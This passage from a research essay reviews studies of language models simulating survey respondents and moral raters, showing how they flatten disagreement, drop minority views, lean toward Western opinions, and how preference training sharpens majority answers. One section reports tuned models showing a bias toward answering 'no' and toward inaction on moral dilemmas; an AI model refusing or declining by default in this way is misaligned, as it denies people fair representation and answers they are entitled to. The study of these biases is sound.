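Li and colleagues also prove that the usual score for simulated respondents, the rate at which they match real ones, rewards homogenization. Suppose 70% of a group hold view A and 30% hold view B, and the model answers A with probability *q*. The chance that it matches a randomly chosen member is

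0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The match rate is highest when *q* = 1, so a model that always gives the modal view matches 70% of the time, while a model that copied the real 70-30 split would match only 58% of the time. The same pattern appeared in their data. On abortion, with groups weighted by size, always giving each group's modal view would score 0.56, GPT-4 scored 0.49, and a perfect copy of the survey's distribution of answers would score 0.44. Choosing a model rater by its match rate will therefore tend to favor one that has lost the minority view. Li and colleagues suspect that training creates the same incentive.

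### Agreement is easy and disagreement is hard

The loss should matter most on questions that divide people, and moral dilemmas allow a test of this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster asks whether it was all right to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. Commenters had given 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. The study asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as commenters had given, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the commenters' share.

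Across all dilemmas, the gap between the two shares averaged 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the best Claude models. Pooling the verdicts of all ten models reduced it to 0.22. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of a given age and gender did not improve on the best plain prompts.

How well the models matched commenters depended on how far the commenters agreed, which the average doesn't show. The models matched them well on dilemmas where at least 90% gave the same verdict. Where commenters split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the pool. On these dilemmas, the models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

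A rater that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do, so a small gap on easy dilemmas does not show that a rater can represent a dispute. Two groups of 32 people drawn from an evenly divided population would differ from each other by about 0.10 on average. A gap of 0.34 is roughly three times what chance would produce, and somewhat smaller than the gap from giving one verdict every time.

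Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The researchers sorted the values that appeared in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common were the same for both, but models used the common values much more heavily. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the values that models cited and 5.5% of those that people cited. Normalized entropy, with 1 as the maximum, was 0.57 for people's values and 0.46 for models', and the difference was largest on the dilemmas that divided people.

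This study has two weaknesses. All the verdicts come from one online community. Also, its members judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings by GPT-4o-mini that removed the forum's style. The retelling was meant to stop models from recalling the thread. Readers of the two versions agreed on the main facts 86% to 92% of the time, but a small change of emphasis could still change the verdict in a close case.

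### Invented agreement among philosophers

Philosophers are a useful test for research on wisdom because they have thought hard about their questions and still disagree. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) uses 277 professional philosophers with public profiles and their answers to a 100-question survey of the profession. The study gave each philosopher a persona listing their university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then placed each philosopher on a five-step scale from accepting a position to rejecting it.

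On an average question, the human answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers, so the models kept roughly 65% to 83% of the human spread, measured by standard deviation. That is far more than in Singapore, but the studies aren't directly comparable. The philosophers had left 81% of the questions unanswered, mostly outside their own fields, and the models gave no usable answer to between 30% and 64%. The human and simulated figures therefore come from different mixtures of people and questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the human variance, but it gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten questions.

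The models were also worst at the questions that depend on personal conviction. Their errors were smallest on whether other minds exist, which almost no philosopher doubts. Errors were more than four times as large on whether one would choose immortality, and nearly that large on arguments for the existence of God.

The models greatly overstated the link between what philosophers study and what they believe. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest such correlation was 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-5.1's answers had a correlation of 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and believing that personal identity is biological. In four models' answers, these specialists were about 43 percentage points more likely than others to hold that view, but the full survey showed no significant difference.

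The models exaggerated other real links. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than their colleagues to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points. The models got one link about right, that most philosophers of religion believe in God. Shi and Haupt admit that their sample had fewer than five specialists in the fields concerned, so the evidence that the models invented agreement comes mainly from the full survey.

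They also tried to reduce the problem with preference training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 3,434 answers from philosophers, pairing each real answer with its opposite and shifting the model towards the real one. Afterwards, the links between answers to different questions were closer to the human pattern, and a measure of the mismatch fell from 0.155 to 0.062. But the answers themselves became more uniform. Entropy fell from 0.662 to 0.605, variance fell by about a third, and on 15 questions the model gave the same answer for every philosopher. Entropy dropped from 1.19 to 0.71 on whether abortion is permissible, though it rose on some questions, such as environmental ethics. A test with one small model and a few thousand examples can't show that all such training fails, but the training didn't restore the spread of answers here.

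### Answers that don't belong together

Language models can also get the links between answers wrong when they simulate ordinary surveys. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of answers was linked, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The link between views on casual sex and views on sex before marriage was 0.40 among real Singaporeans, but 0.88 among personas that answered all the questions at once. Links between moral answers were slightly too strong on average, while links between answers about immigration were too weak.

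Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers for smaller groups did not add up to its answer for the whole population, as they would in a real survey. When they described personas by sex, race and education, its most likely answer overall was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion, which is what half of the survey's respondents said. When they added religion to the personas, its most likely answer for the same simulated population became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger.

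### Missing kinds of people

A silicon sample could match the real percentages on every question and still contain no one who resembles some of the real respondents. If 100 people answered 100 questions and we randomly shuffled the answers to each question among them separately, every percentage would stay the same, but each person's combination of answers would be scrambled. One of the new respondents might attend church every week and say that God doesn't matter to them.

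Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proposed a measure that catches this, the respondent coverage gap. They treat a person's full set of answers as a point and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For each real person they find the nearest simulated one. They then take the distance that 95% of people fall within and divide it by the same figure for the nearest other real person:

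coverage gap = (95th-percentile distance to the nearest persona) / (95th-percentile distance to the nearest other person)

A value of 1 means the personas cover the population as well as a second sample of real people would. Higher values mean the people who are hardest to match are further from any persona than from one another.

They tested six models against American respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 election survey, using 100 questions from each survey. For each of hundreds of groups with shared traits, such as women in their thirties, they compared 100 personas with 100 real people. They also included three simple statistical methods as baselines. The first was essentially the reshuffling just described, the second also imitated the correlations between pairs of answers, and the third assumed two types of people and drew answers separately for each type.

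| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical method using links between pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Statistical method using two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Reshuffled answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

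All six models covered people less well than reshuffled answers did. The three statistical methods had an advantage because they used the answers of the same people they were tested against. The second sample of real people is a fairer standard, and the models also covered people less well than that sample did.

Correcting the percentages for every question helped but didn't close the gap, and neither did producing more personas. Three models were still between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 personas for each 100 people, while reshuffled answers reached 1.00. Larger models did a little better, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched reshuffled answers on the election survey. No model did better than the method that used pairs of answers in any setting tested.

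Kumagae and Kaneko also reversed the measure, taking the distance from each persona to the nearest real person. On the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced personas close to typical people and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss 20B produced some personas unlike anybody in the survey, so their personas could vary widely and still miss real minorities.

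### What counts as a fair comparison

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Taiwan, seems to contradict much of this. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after the country's 2024 election. The researchers gave three open models each person's demographic traits, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the percentage of the population that gave each answer. The models then had to predict the person's answers to 14 other questions. The benchmark was a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, trained on about 960 other respondents at a time.

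| Predictor | Exact match with the person | Retained spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 46.6% | none |
| Simple regression on demographic traits | 47.0% | 38% |
| Random forest on traits and 28 answers | 58.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 84% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 67% |

Two of the three language models kept more spread than the random forest. Ku and colleagues conclude that homogenization comes partly from the prediction task and is not unique to language models.

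The best possible predictions of people's answers vary less than the answers themselves when the known facts about those people don't fully explain what they think. The best guess for each person is the average answer of people like them. If the known facts explain a share R² of the variance in a group's answers, these guesses retain √R² of the spread, measured as standard deviation. For example, if age, religion and education explain 10% of the variance in views on euthanasia, a perfect predictor that used only those traits would retain about 32% of the spread.

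But a silicon sample is supposed to look like a group of people, including the differences that their traits don't explain. *Answering the persona, not the person* draws on survey theory, which treats a human answer as a stable part plus a random part. If the simulated answers behave like human ones, a persona's traits should predict its answers no better than the same traits predict a real person's. A digital twin that predicts one person's vote can fairly be compared with a statistical predictor that has the same information, but a silicon sample that stands in for a population should be compared with a second sample of people, which would have a retained spread of about 100%.

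By that standard the Taiwanese models still fell short, and some of the spread they kept was error. When the survey asked people to place themselves between independence and unification with China on a scale from 0 to 10, answers from gpt-oss varied 24% more than people's, and Qwen's varied 12% more. The three models gave the right answer only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest. On whether it would be good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament, gpt-oss kept only 32% of the spread. An average of 85% therefore combines questions with far too little variation and others with too much.

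The models in Taiwan also had much more information than GPT-5.4 had in Singapore. They were given 28 of each person's own answers and population percentages that showed how divided people were, while the Singapore personas had only 14 traits. Singapore's retained spread was 24%, compared with 38% for the closest Taiwanese equivalent, the regression on traits alone. The surveys are too different to draw much from that gap. Still, GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each person with randomness switched on, so it could have produced variation that traits can't explain, but it produced none on seven moral questions.

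A model may hold more information about human disagreement than its personas show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that asking a model once for the whole distribution of answers matched the human results much more closely than adding up its individual answers. The share of answers that would have to change to match the human results fell from 46% to 22%.

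### What each loss would do to a wisdom vote

Losing disagreement doesn't always change a moral graph. If 60 of 100 people think that someone became wiser and 95 of 100 personas think so too, a simple majority rule draws the same arrow. The danger is greatest when people are closely divided, because a model that sticks to one side can easily pick the wrong one. The Reddit dilemmas suggest that models also match people worst in those cases. Near-unanimous personas would rarely trigger the stricter rule in the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report. The share of unresolved conflicts, about 4% in the American trial, could then fall towards zero, and the graph would make those conflicts look resolved.

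It matters much less if model raters get the links between answers to different questions wrong. Each participant in the trial judged only three stories, and the method counts the votes on each arrow separately, so shuffling an arrow's votes among the people who judged it would not change the graph. The links would matter for testing whether each person's own judgments can be put in a consistent order, as the practice of following referrals assumes.

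Wrong links between people's backgrounds and their answers are more serious, because the case for moral graphs depends on what experienced people know. The 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion produced 20 different values. A model that treats experience the way GPT-5.1 treated a specialism in the philosophy of biology could give nearly all of these participants the same value. The graph would then appear to confirm that experienced people agree, even though the agreement came from the model.

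Minority insight suffers most when model raters leave out whole kinds of people, mainly because the values those people would propose are lost. In the example of the grieving friend, leaving out the 5 widowed people would rarely change a majority, but a fully synthetic graph would probably lack the value that only they proposed. That value would survive if people wrote the cards and a model only voted on them. Adding more personas of the same kind wouldn't help much, since 10,000 of them still failed to cover 100 real respondents.

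## Whose view the model settles on

A model's answers can cluster tightly around something other than the majority view, though many people assume otherwise. On divorce, GPT-5.4's Singaporean personas gave answers that clustered well above the average for real Singaporeans.

A model rater could settle on at least four kinds of answer. It could give the answer most people in a country would give, or the one a typical member of a named group, such as Baptist women from Alabama, would give. It could give the view common among the people who wrote its training text or rated its answers. It could also give an answer that few people anywhere would choose. On easy questions the first three are the same, so people often call any of them "the majority view".

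### One question, four possible answers

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests a chat model made by Anthropic on questions from two international surveys. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or something that depends on the situation. With no further instructions, the model chose "depends" 67.3% of the time and "unacceptable" 0.8%. Among both Americans and Russians, about 31% chose "unacceptable". When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5%, while 42.1% of Russians surveyed chose "acceptable".

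Suppose somebody wants model raters to stand in for Russians on this question.

| Where the model could settle | Answer |
|---|---|
| The national majority | There isn't one; the modal view is "acceptable", at 42% |
| The modal member of a named group | Probably "unacceptable", if the group is devout Orthodox Christians |
| The people who wrote or rated the training text | Mixed, with perhaps three in ten saying "unacceptable" |
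| A position that few people hold | "Depends", which at most 27% of Russians chose |

Neither prompt produced the most common Russian view. The plain prompt mostly produced "depends". The prompt about Russia produced an answer that fewer than a third of Russians gave, which the model justified with Orthodox Christian morality. That may describe devout Russians well, but it does not represent most of the country.

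The row on training text is the least certain. The people whose feedback shaped this model were mostly North Americans, and their demographics roughly matched the US census. If the model had copied their views, about three in ten of its answers should have been "unacceptable", but almost none were. However, those people were judging whether answers were helpful. Someone who disapproves of premarital sex may still prefer a chatbot that declines to judge, so raters can steer a model toward an answer they wouldn't give themselves.

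### How researchers measure closeness

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this research in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. For each question, they compared the share of people who chose each option with the probability that a model gave it. They did this for the whole country and for 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

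Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement that would turn one set of percentages into the other. Moving 10% of the answers two steps along the scale costs 0.2. They divide by the longest possible move, so the score for a question with *N* options is

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

and they average this over all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Here is an invented question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

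| Who answers | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model that always gives the modal view | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that always gives option 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that always gives the most popular answer scores worst. The one that scores best has no information about these people and divides its answers equally. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model has adopted a group's majority view.

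This happens in real data too. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, what percentage of people would choose each option, and compared its estimates with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's estimates.

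Durmus and colleagues instead used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. It suits the question about unmarried adults because its four answers don't form a scale.

### The default view, then and now

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the country as a whole than any model was. The models trained only to predict text came closest to people on lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models that were also trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

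A model's closest group may still not be a very close match. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the newest model in the test, scored 0.72 with liberals, its best match by ideology, and 0.66 with the very conservative. The much smaller and older ada scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group, though probably not because it modeled Americans' views better. It was the only model that didn't improve when the researchers told it which group to imitate, so its high scores may come from spreading its answers widely, like the last model in the table.

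Text-davinci-003, by contrast, typically gave one option a probability above 99%. To see whose views this reflected, Santurkar and colleagues made a sharpened version of each group's answers, in which nearly everyone chose the group's most common answer. The model matched the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates better than their real ones. It expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time, exaggerating Democrats' support for him. Its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives, so one could not have predicted its answer to the Christian girl's question about abortion from its liberal average.

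All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, frequent churchgoers and the widowed. In the example of the grieving friend, the widowed knew something that others didn't.

Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Even when asked in Russian, the model gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

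Being close to a country's views is different from giving its majority view. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy. The model's answer, a good democracy, was probably the majority view in the United States, but at most 17% of Russians held it.

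Newer studies have mostly found the same order of countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which models were closest to the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland and furthest from Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Asking in the local language helped only a little. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that models simulate people from some countries much less accurately than people from others, on both the World Values Survey and a second international survey.

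Chinese models also seem to lean toward American culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight leading models, two of them Chinese. American culture dominated their default answers and was also the easiest culture for them to adopt on request. None of the eight closely matched Chinese culture, even when the prompt asked for it.

When Durmus and colleagues named a country in the prompt, the model's answers became most similar overall to those of people there. Its answer to a single question can still be badly wrong, as the Russian answer about unmarried adults shows.

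The political lean is harder to track over time because few researchers have repeated the 60-group comparison in the same form. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) offers indirect evidence. The researchers trained models to answer as particular Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters, using opinions each had already stated. The models still did worse on centrist and right-wing profiles and struggled to predict neutral answers.

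The biggest change since 2023 is in what researchers ask models for. Liu and colleagues compared the percentages a model states with the answer it gives when it must pick one option. The stated percentages matched people better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80. But the two methods disagreed about the most popular answer on 37% of questions. A model rater could therefore vote yes on a story when asked directly but forecast a majority for no. Neither method was clearly better at finding the answer people favoured.

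### Speaking for a named group

When a persona prompt asks for one member of a group, models tend to give the group's most common answer. Some researchers now train for this deliberately. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models on OpinionQA to take the stance that a demographic group "most often takes". It used separate training data for each of 13 groups and excluded questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common view. A model that learned this perfectly would always give the most common Protestant view when answering as a Protestant, and would never represent Protestants who disagree.

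Ordinary personas often repeat the same answer, even without special training. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers put each question to the same persona 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were the same.

A persona may not even represent a group's modal member. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) found that personas often resemble what outsiders imagine a group's members to be like. They recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test which set of free-text answers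 was closer to those of personas from four models, including GPT-4.

When the questions were about what it is like to belong to the group, personas of White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. White personas did better on political topics, but the other two groups' personas were still closer to the outsiders' version in most comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing someone with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might well imagine such an answer, but it has little to do with what blind people think about immigration.

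Wang and colleagues suggest that text that mentions an identity often comes from people outside that group, because people rarely state their own identity when they write. In support of this, Black personas usually came closer to how Black people describe themselves when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man". The same change made little difference for White personas.

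They also found that personas varied less than people on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers from each group into five categories, the GPT models' answers tended to fall into only three. The models' non-binary personas kept describing the difficulty of having others ignore their pronouns, while a real participant explained using both "he" and "they". These models date from 2023, and newer ones may portray people better. But moral graphs could have the same problem, since a persona of "a woman who has considered an abortion" could easily repeat what other people suppose such a woman has learned.

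Accuracy also varies between groups. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work in Singapore that found personas more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

### Personas across cultures

Richer personas can move a model far from its default. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places societies on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular values. The other runs from a concern with survival and security to self-expression, which is associated with trust and tolerance.

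The personas covered every combination of levels of ten cultural traits, including religiosity, national pride and trust in others, for a total of 93,312. The open model gpt-oss 20B wrote a short profile for each, and a model then answered survey questions in character. With no persona, the model's answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. With personas, they spread over a much wider area than real countries occupy, though they still leaned towards secular values.

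The researchers compared the personas' answers with those of real people from the same continent, with the same type of settlement and education. The average score, based on the same kind of distance as Santurkar's, was about 0.8, but individual groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.84. European city-dwellers with degrees were by far the largest group, with 32,716 personas, and the model matched them closely on only 53% of questions.

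Greco and colleagues also gave the personas a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. Scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied clearly with the personas' culture, while scores for care and equality barely changed. For example, purity scores rose with religiosity, and loyalty scores rose with national pride.

This fits the idea that care and equality are concerns people share everywhere, but the test can't confirm it, because the researchers compared the personas' moral scores with scores that another model had inferred from the ten traits, not with people's answers to the questionnaire. Some of the variation was also inevitable, since a persona described as very religious will naturally care about purity. If the pattern carried over to wisdom comparisons, personas might divide over "Religious Adherence" and vote almost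 unanimously on a card about compassion, whether or not real people agree about compassion.

### Answers that few people would give

Sometimes a model's answers don't match those of any group. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Thirteen dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

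People tend to prefer harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that they cause, and this bias was stronger in the models. The models were also more altruistic than people overall, but this depended on the wording. One example is a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

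Most of the models also tended to answer "no". In one experiment, 491 people and the models judged everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Some versions asked about doing something and others about not doing it. The wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7. A model that answers "no" both to helping a roommate and to not helping hasn't taken any position, even a minority one, but a researcher who used only one wording would record its answer as one.

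Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, because a version of Llama without that tuning didn't show them. Newer models may well differ in how strongly they lean towards "no", so a measurement of one model is weak evidence about the next.

Oh and Demberg (2025) showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up. A gap between models and people measured with a single wording may therefore come from the labels.

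Nobody has tested these biases on wisdom comparisons, but they could matter. The grieving friend's story describes someone who stops trying to cheer people up and learns to sit with them, which is a move towards doing less. A model biased towards inaction might answer "yes" for that reason alone. A bias towards answering "no" would remove arrows from the graph, including ones that most people support. A simple check is to ask the model separately whether the person became wiser and whether they became less wise, and to treat two noes as "not sure".

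### When "majority view" is the right name

A model's answer can fairly be called the "majority view" when most of a particular population gives the same answer. This seems common where people's first thoughts are alike. In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B give its first word associations for about 12,000 cue words, 100 times each, and compared them with associations from about 90,000 English speakers. For moral words, the model almost always agreed with people on the most frequent association, but its answers were less varied and more abstract overall.

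Language models simulate survey answers more accurately on questions that follow party lines. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, built GPT-5.2 personas of 2,000 American adults for the polling firm Verasight and compared the personas' answers with the adults' own. The average error was 2.5 percentage points on whether to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, but 30 points on people's own experience of inadequate medical care. Over 52 questions, the average error was 14.5 points.

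In the same test, the personas chose popular answers less often than people did and rare answers more often, which seems to contradict a pull to the majority. Morris and Leff take this to mean that the model spreads its answers when it is unsure. But the same averages could also arise if the personas agreed with each other on every question and sometimes all chose the less popular answer. Suppose 70% of people choose A on each of ten questions, while the personas all choose A on six and all choose B on the other four. On average, the personas choose A only 60% of the time, even though they are unanimous on every question.

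Questions about personal experience had some of the largest errors, and wisdom comparisons depend more on experience than on political party. These comparisons also offer no existing majority for a model to copy, because the relevant majority forms only after people have read the story. Calling a model's vote "the majority view" would therefore imply a match with that majority that nobody has checked.

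Even a correct vote can be misleading. In the abortion case, the value that rose was "Informed Autonomy", which was also the most common value among participants who had faced that choice. A model rater would probably vote for it too, since models cited autonomy far more often than people did on the Reddit dilemmas. The vote would match the view of experienced people, but it might only reflect the model's general tendency to favour autonomy. A better test would use a case where people with experience reject the answer that models usually give.

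## How training produces the pull

Developers make a chat model by gathering text, training a model to predict it, and then tuning the result into an assistant, usually with some preference training. Whoever runs the finished model also decides how to turn its probabilities into answers. Minority views can get lost at any of these stages, but most of the loss seems to happen during tuning.

### The people who wrote the text

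A model learns how to treat a grieving friend from what people have written about grief. In the earlier example, 5 people in 100 were widowed and advised keeping the friend company. If widowed people wrote only 1 post in 100 on the subject, a model that copied the posts perfectly would still underrepresent their advice.

The language of the training text skews the mix further. Liu and colleagues describe OLMo 3.1's training text as mostly English and centred on the West. More text in the language of the people surveyed probably helps. Qwen3.5 27B did better than Gemma 3 27B on the Taiwanese survey, which Ku and colleagues think is likely due to its stronger Chinese training data. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

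The training text can't fully explain the pull, because Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback resembled different groups of Americans than models trained only to predict text did.

### What predicting the next word rewards

During text prediction, the training procedure penalises a model for each word by the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that word. Suppose that 70 of 100 similar texts continue with "yes" and 30 with "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*. The average penalty is

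−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If 70% of writers answer "yes" to a question and a model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, the model's average log loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At *q* = 0.99 it is 1.39. The match rate favours always giving the majority's answer, but log loss rewards a model for learning how writers are split.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model, which is trained only to predict text, is a strong starting point for simulating a population. But base models are awkward to use. When the researchers described a setting and asked a question, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers and the rest on other ways of continuing the text.

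### How preference training sharpens a majority

Preference training often has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the gap between two scores reproduces how often raters preferred one to the other:

share preferring A to B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between the rewards is ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high rewards, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number *beta* sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the result is

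trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / beta)

Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 60%, so the odds on A are 1.5 to 1. With a beta of 0.1, the reward gap multiplies those odds by 1.5 to the power 10. The new odds are 1.5 to the power 11, or about 86 to 1, and the model gives A 98.9% of the time. With a beta of 1, the new odds are 1.5 squared and the model gives A 69% of the time.

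| Beta | A's share from an even start | A's share from a 60/40 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.9% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' 60% only if the starting model favors neither answer and beta, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress that a perfect reward model wouldn't fix this, because the starting model's lean still affects the result alongside the raters' preferences. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. Without any penalty, a 51–49 split among raters would make the model give the majority's answer every time.

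Xiao and colleagues also checked whether two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, started out strongly favouring some answers over others. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They are unsure why, but suspect length, since the probability of a text shrinks with every word. Length would not matter for a one-word vote on a story, though a model could still start out strongly favouring "yes".

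Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically choose a beta between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model that was equally likely to give either before training with a beta of 0.1 would end up giving the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

Sharpening can filter out raters' mistakes. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data that Slocum and colleagues used, and other researchers think that much of this was random error. If the 40% who chose B had misread the question, a model that gave A 98.9% of the time would be better than one that copied their mistake. But the training treats careless and insightful votes the same way.

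The formula describes the end of the process, but developers usually stop earlier, which reduces the bias without removing it. Their raters mostly compare chat answers and are rarely asked whether somebody in a story became wiser, so the 98.9% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for wisdom votes.

### Pooling raters who disagree

The winning answer may not be the one most raters like best. Suppose a chatbot can give the Christian girl three replies about abortion. Reply A tells her to follow her church's teaching, B suggests that she talk to someone she trusts, and C tells her the choice is hers alone. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

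| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that a single reward fitted to such a mixed group ranks the options by average win rate, assuming raters compare every pair equally often. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that also gives credit for second place, so B gets the highest reward although most raters put A first.

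Training then sharpens that ranking into a strong preference for B. Fitting rewards to these numbers puts B about 0.31 above A. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and beta is 0.1, the trained model would give B about 95% of the time, even though only 40% of the raters ranked B first. Pooling might explain why chat models so often choose mild answers, such as when Durmus and colleagues' model answered "depends" on sex between unmarried adults. They did not test that explanation.

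The result also depends on which options are available and on whether raters vote honestly. If the 60 raters who like A falsely ranked B last, A's average win rate would stay at 0.6, B's would fall to 0.4, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences in this way.

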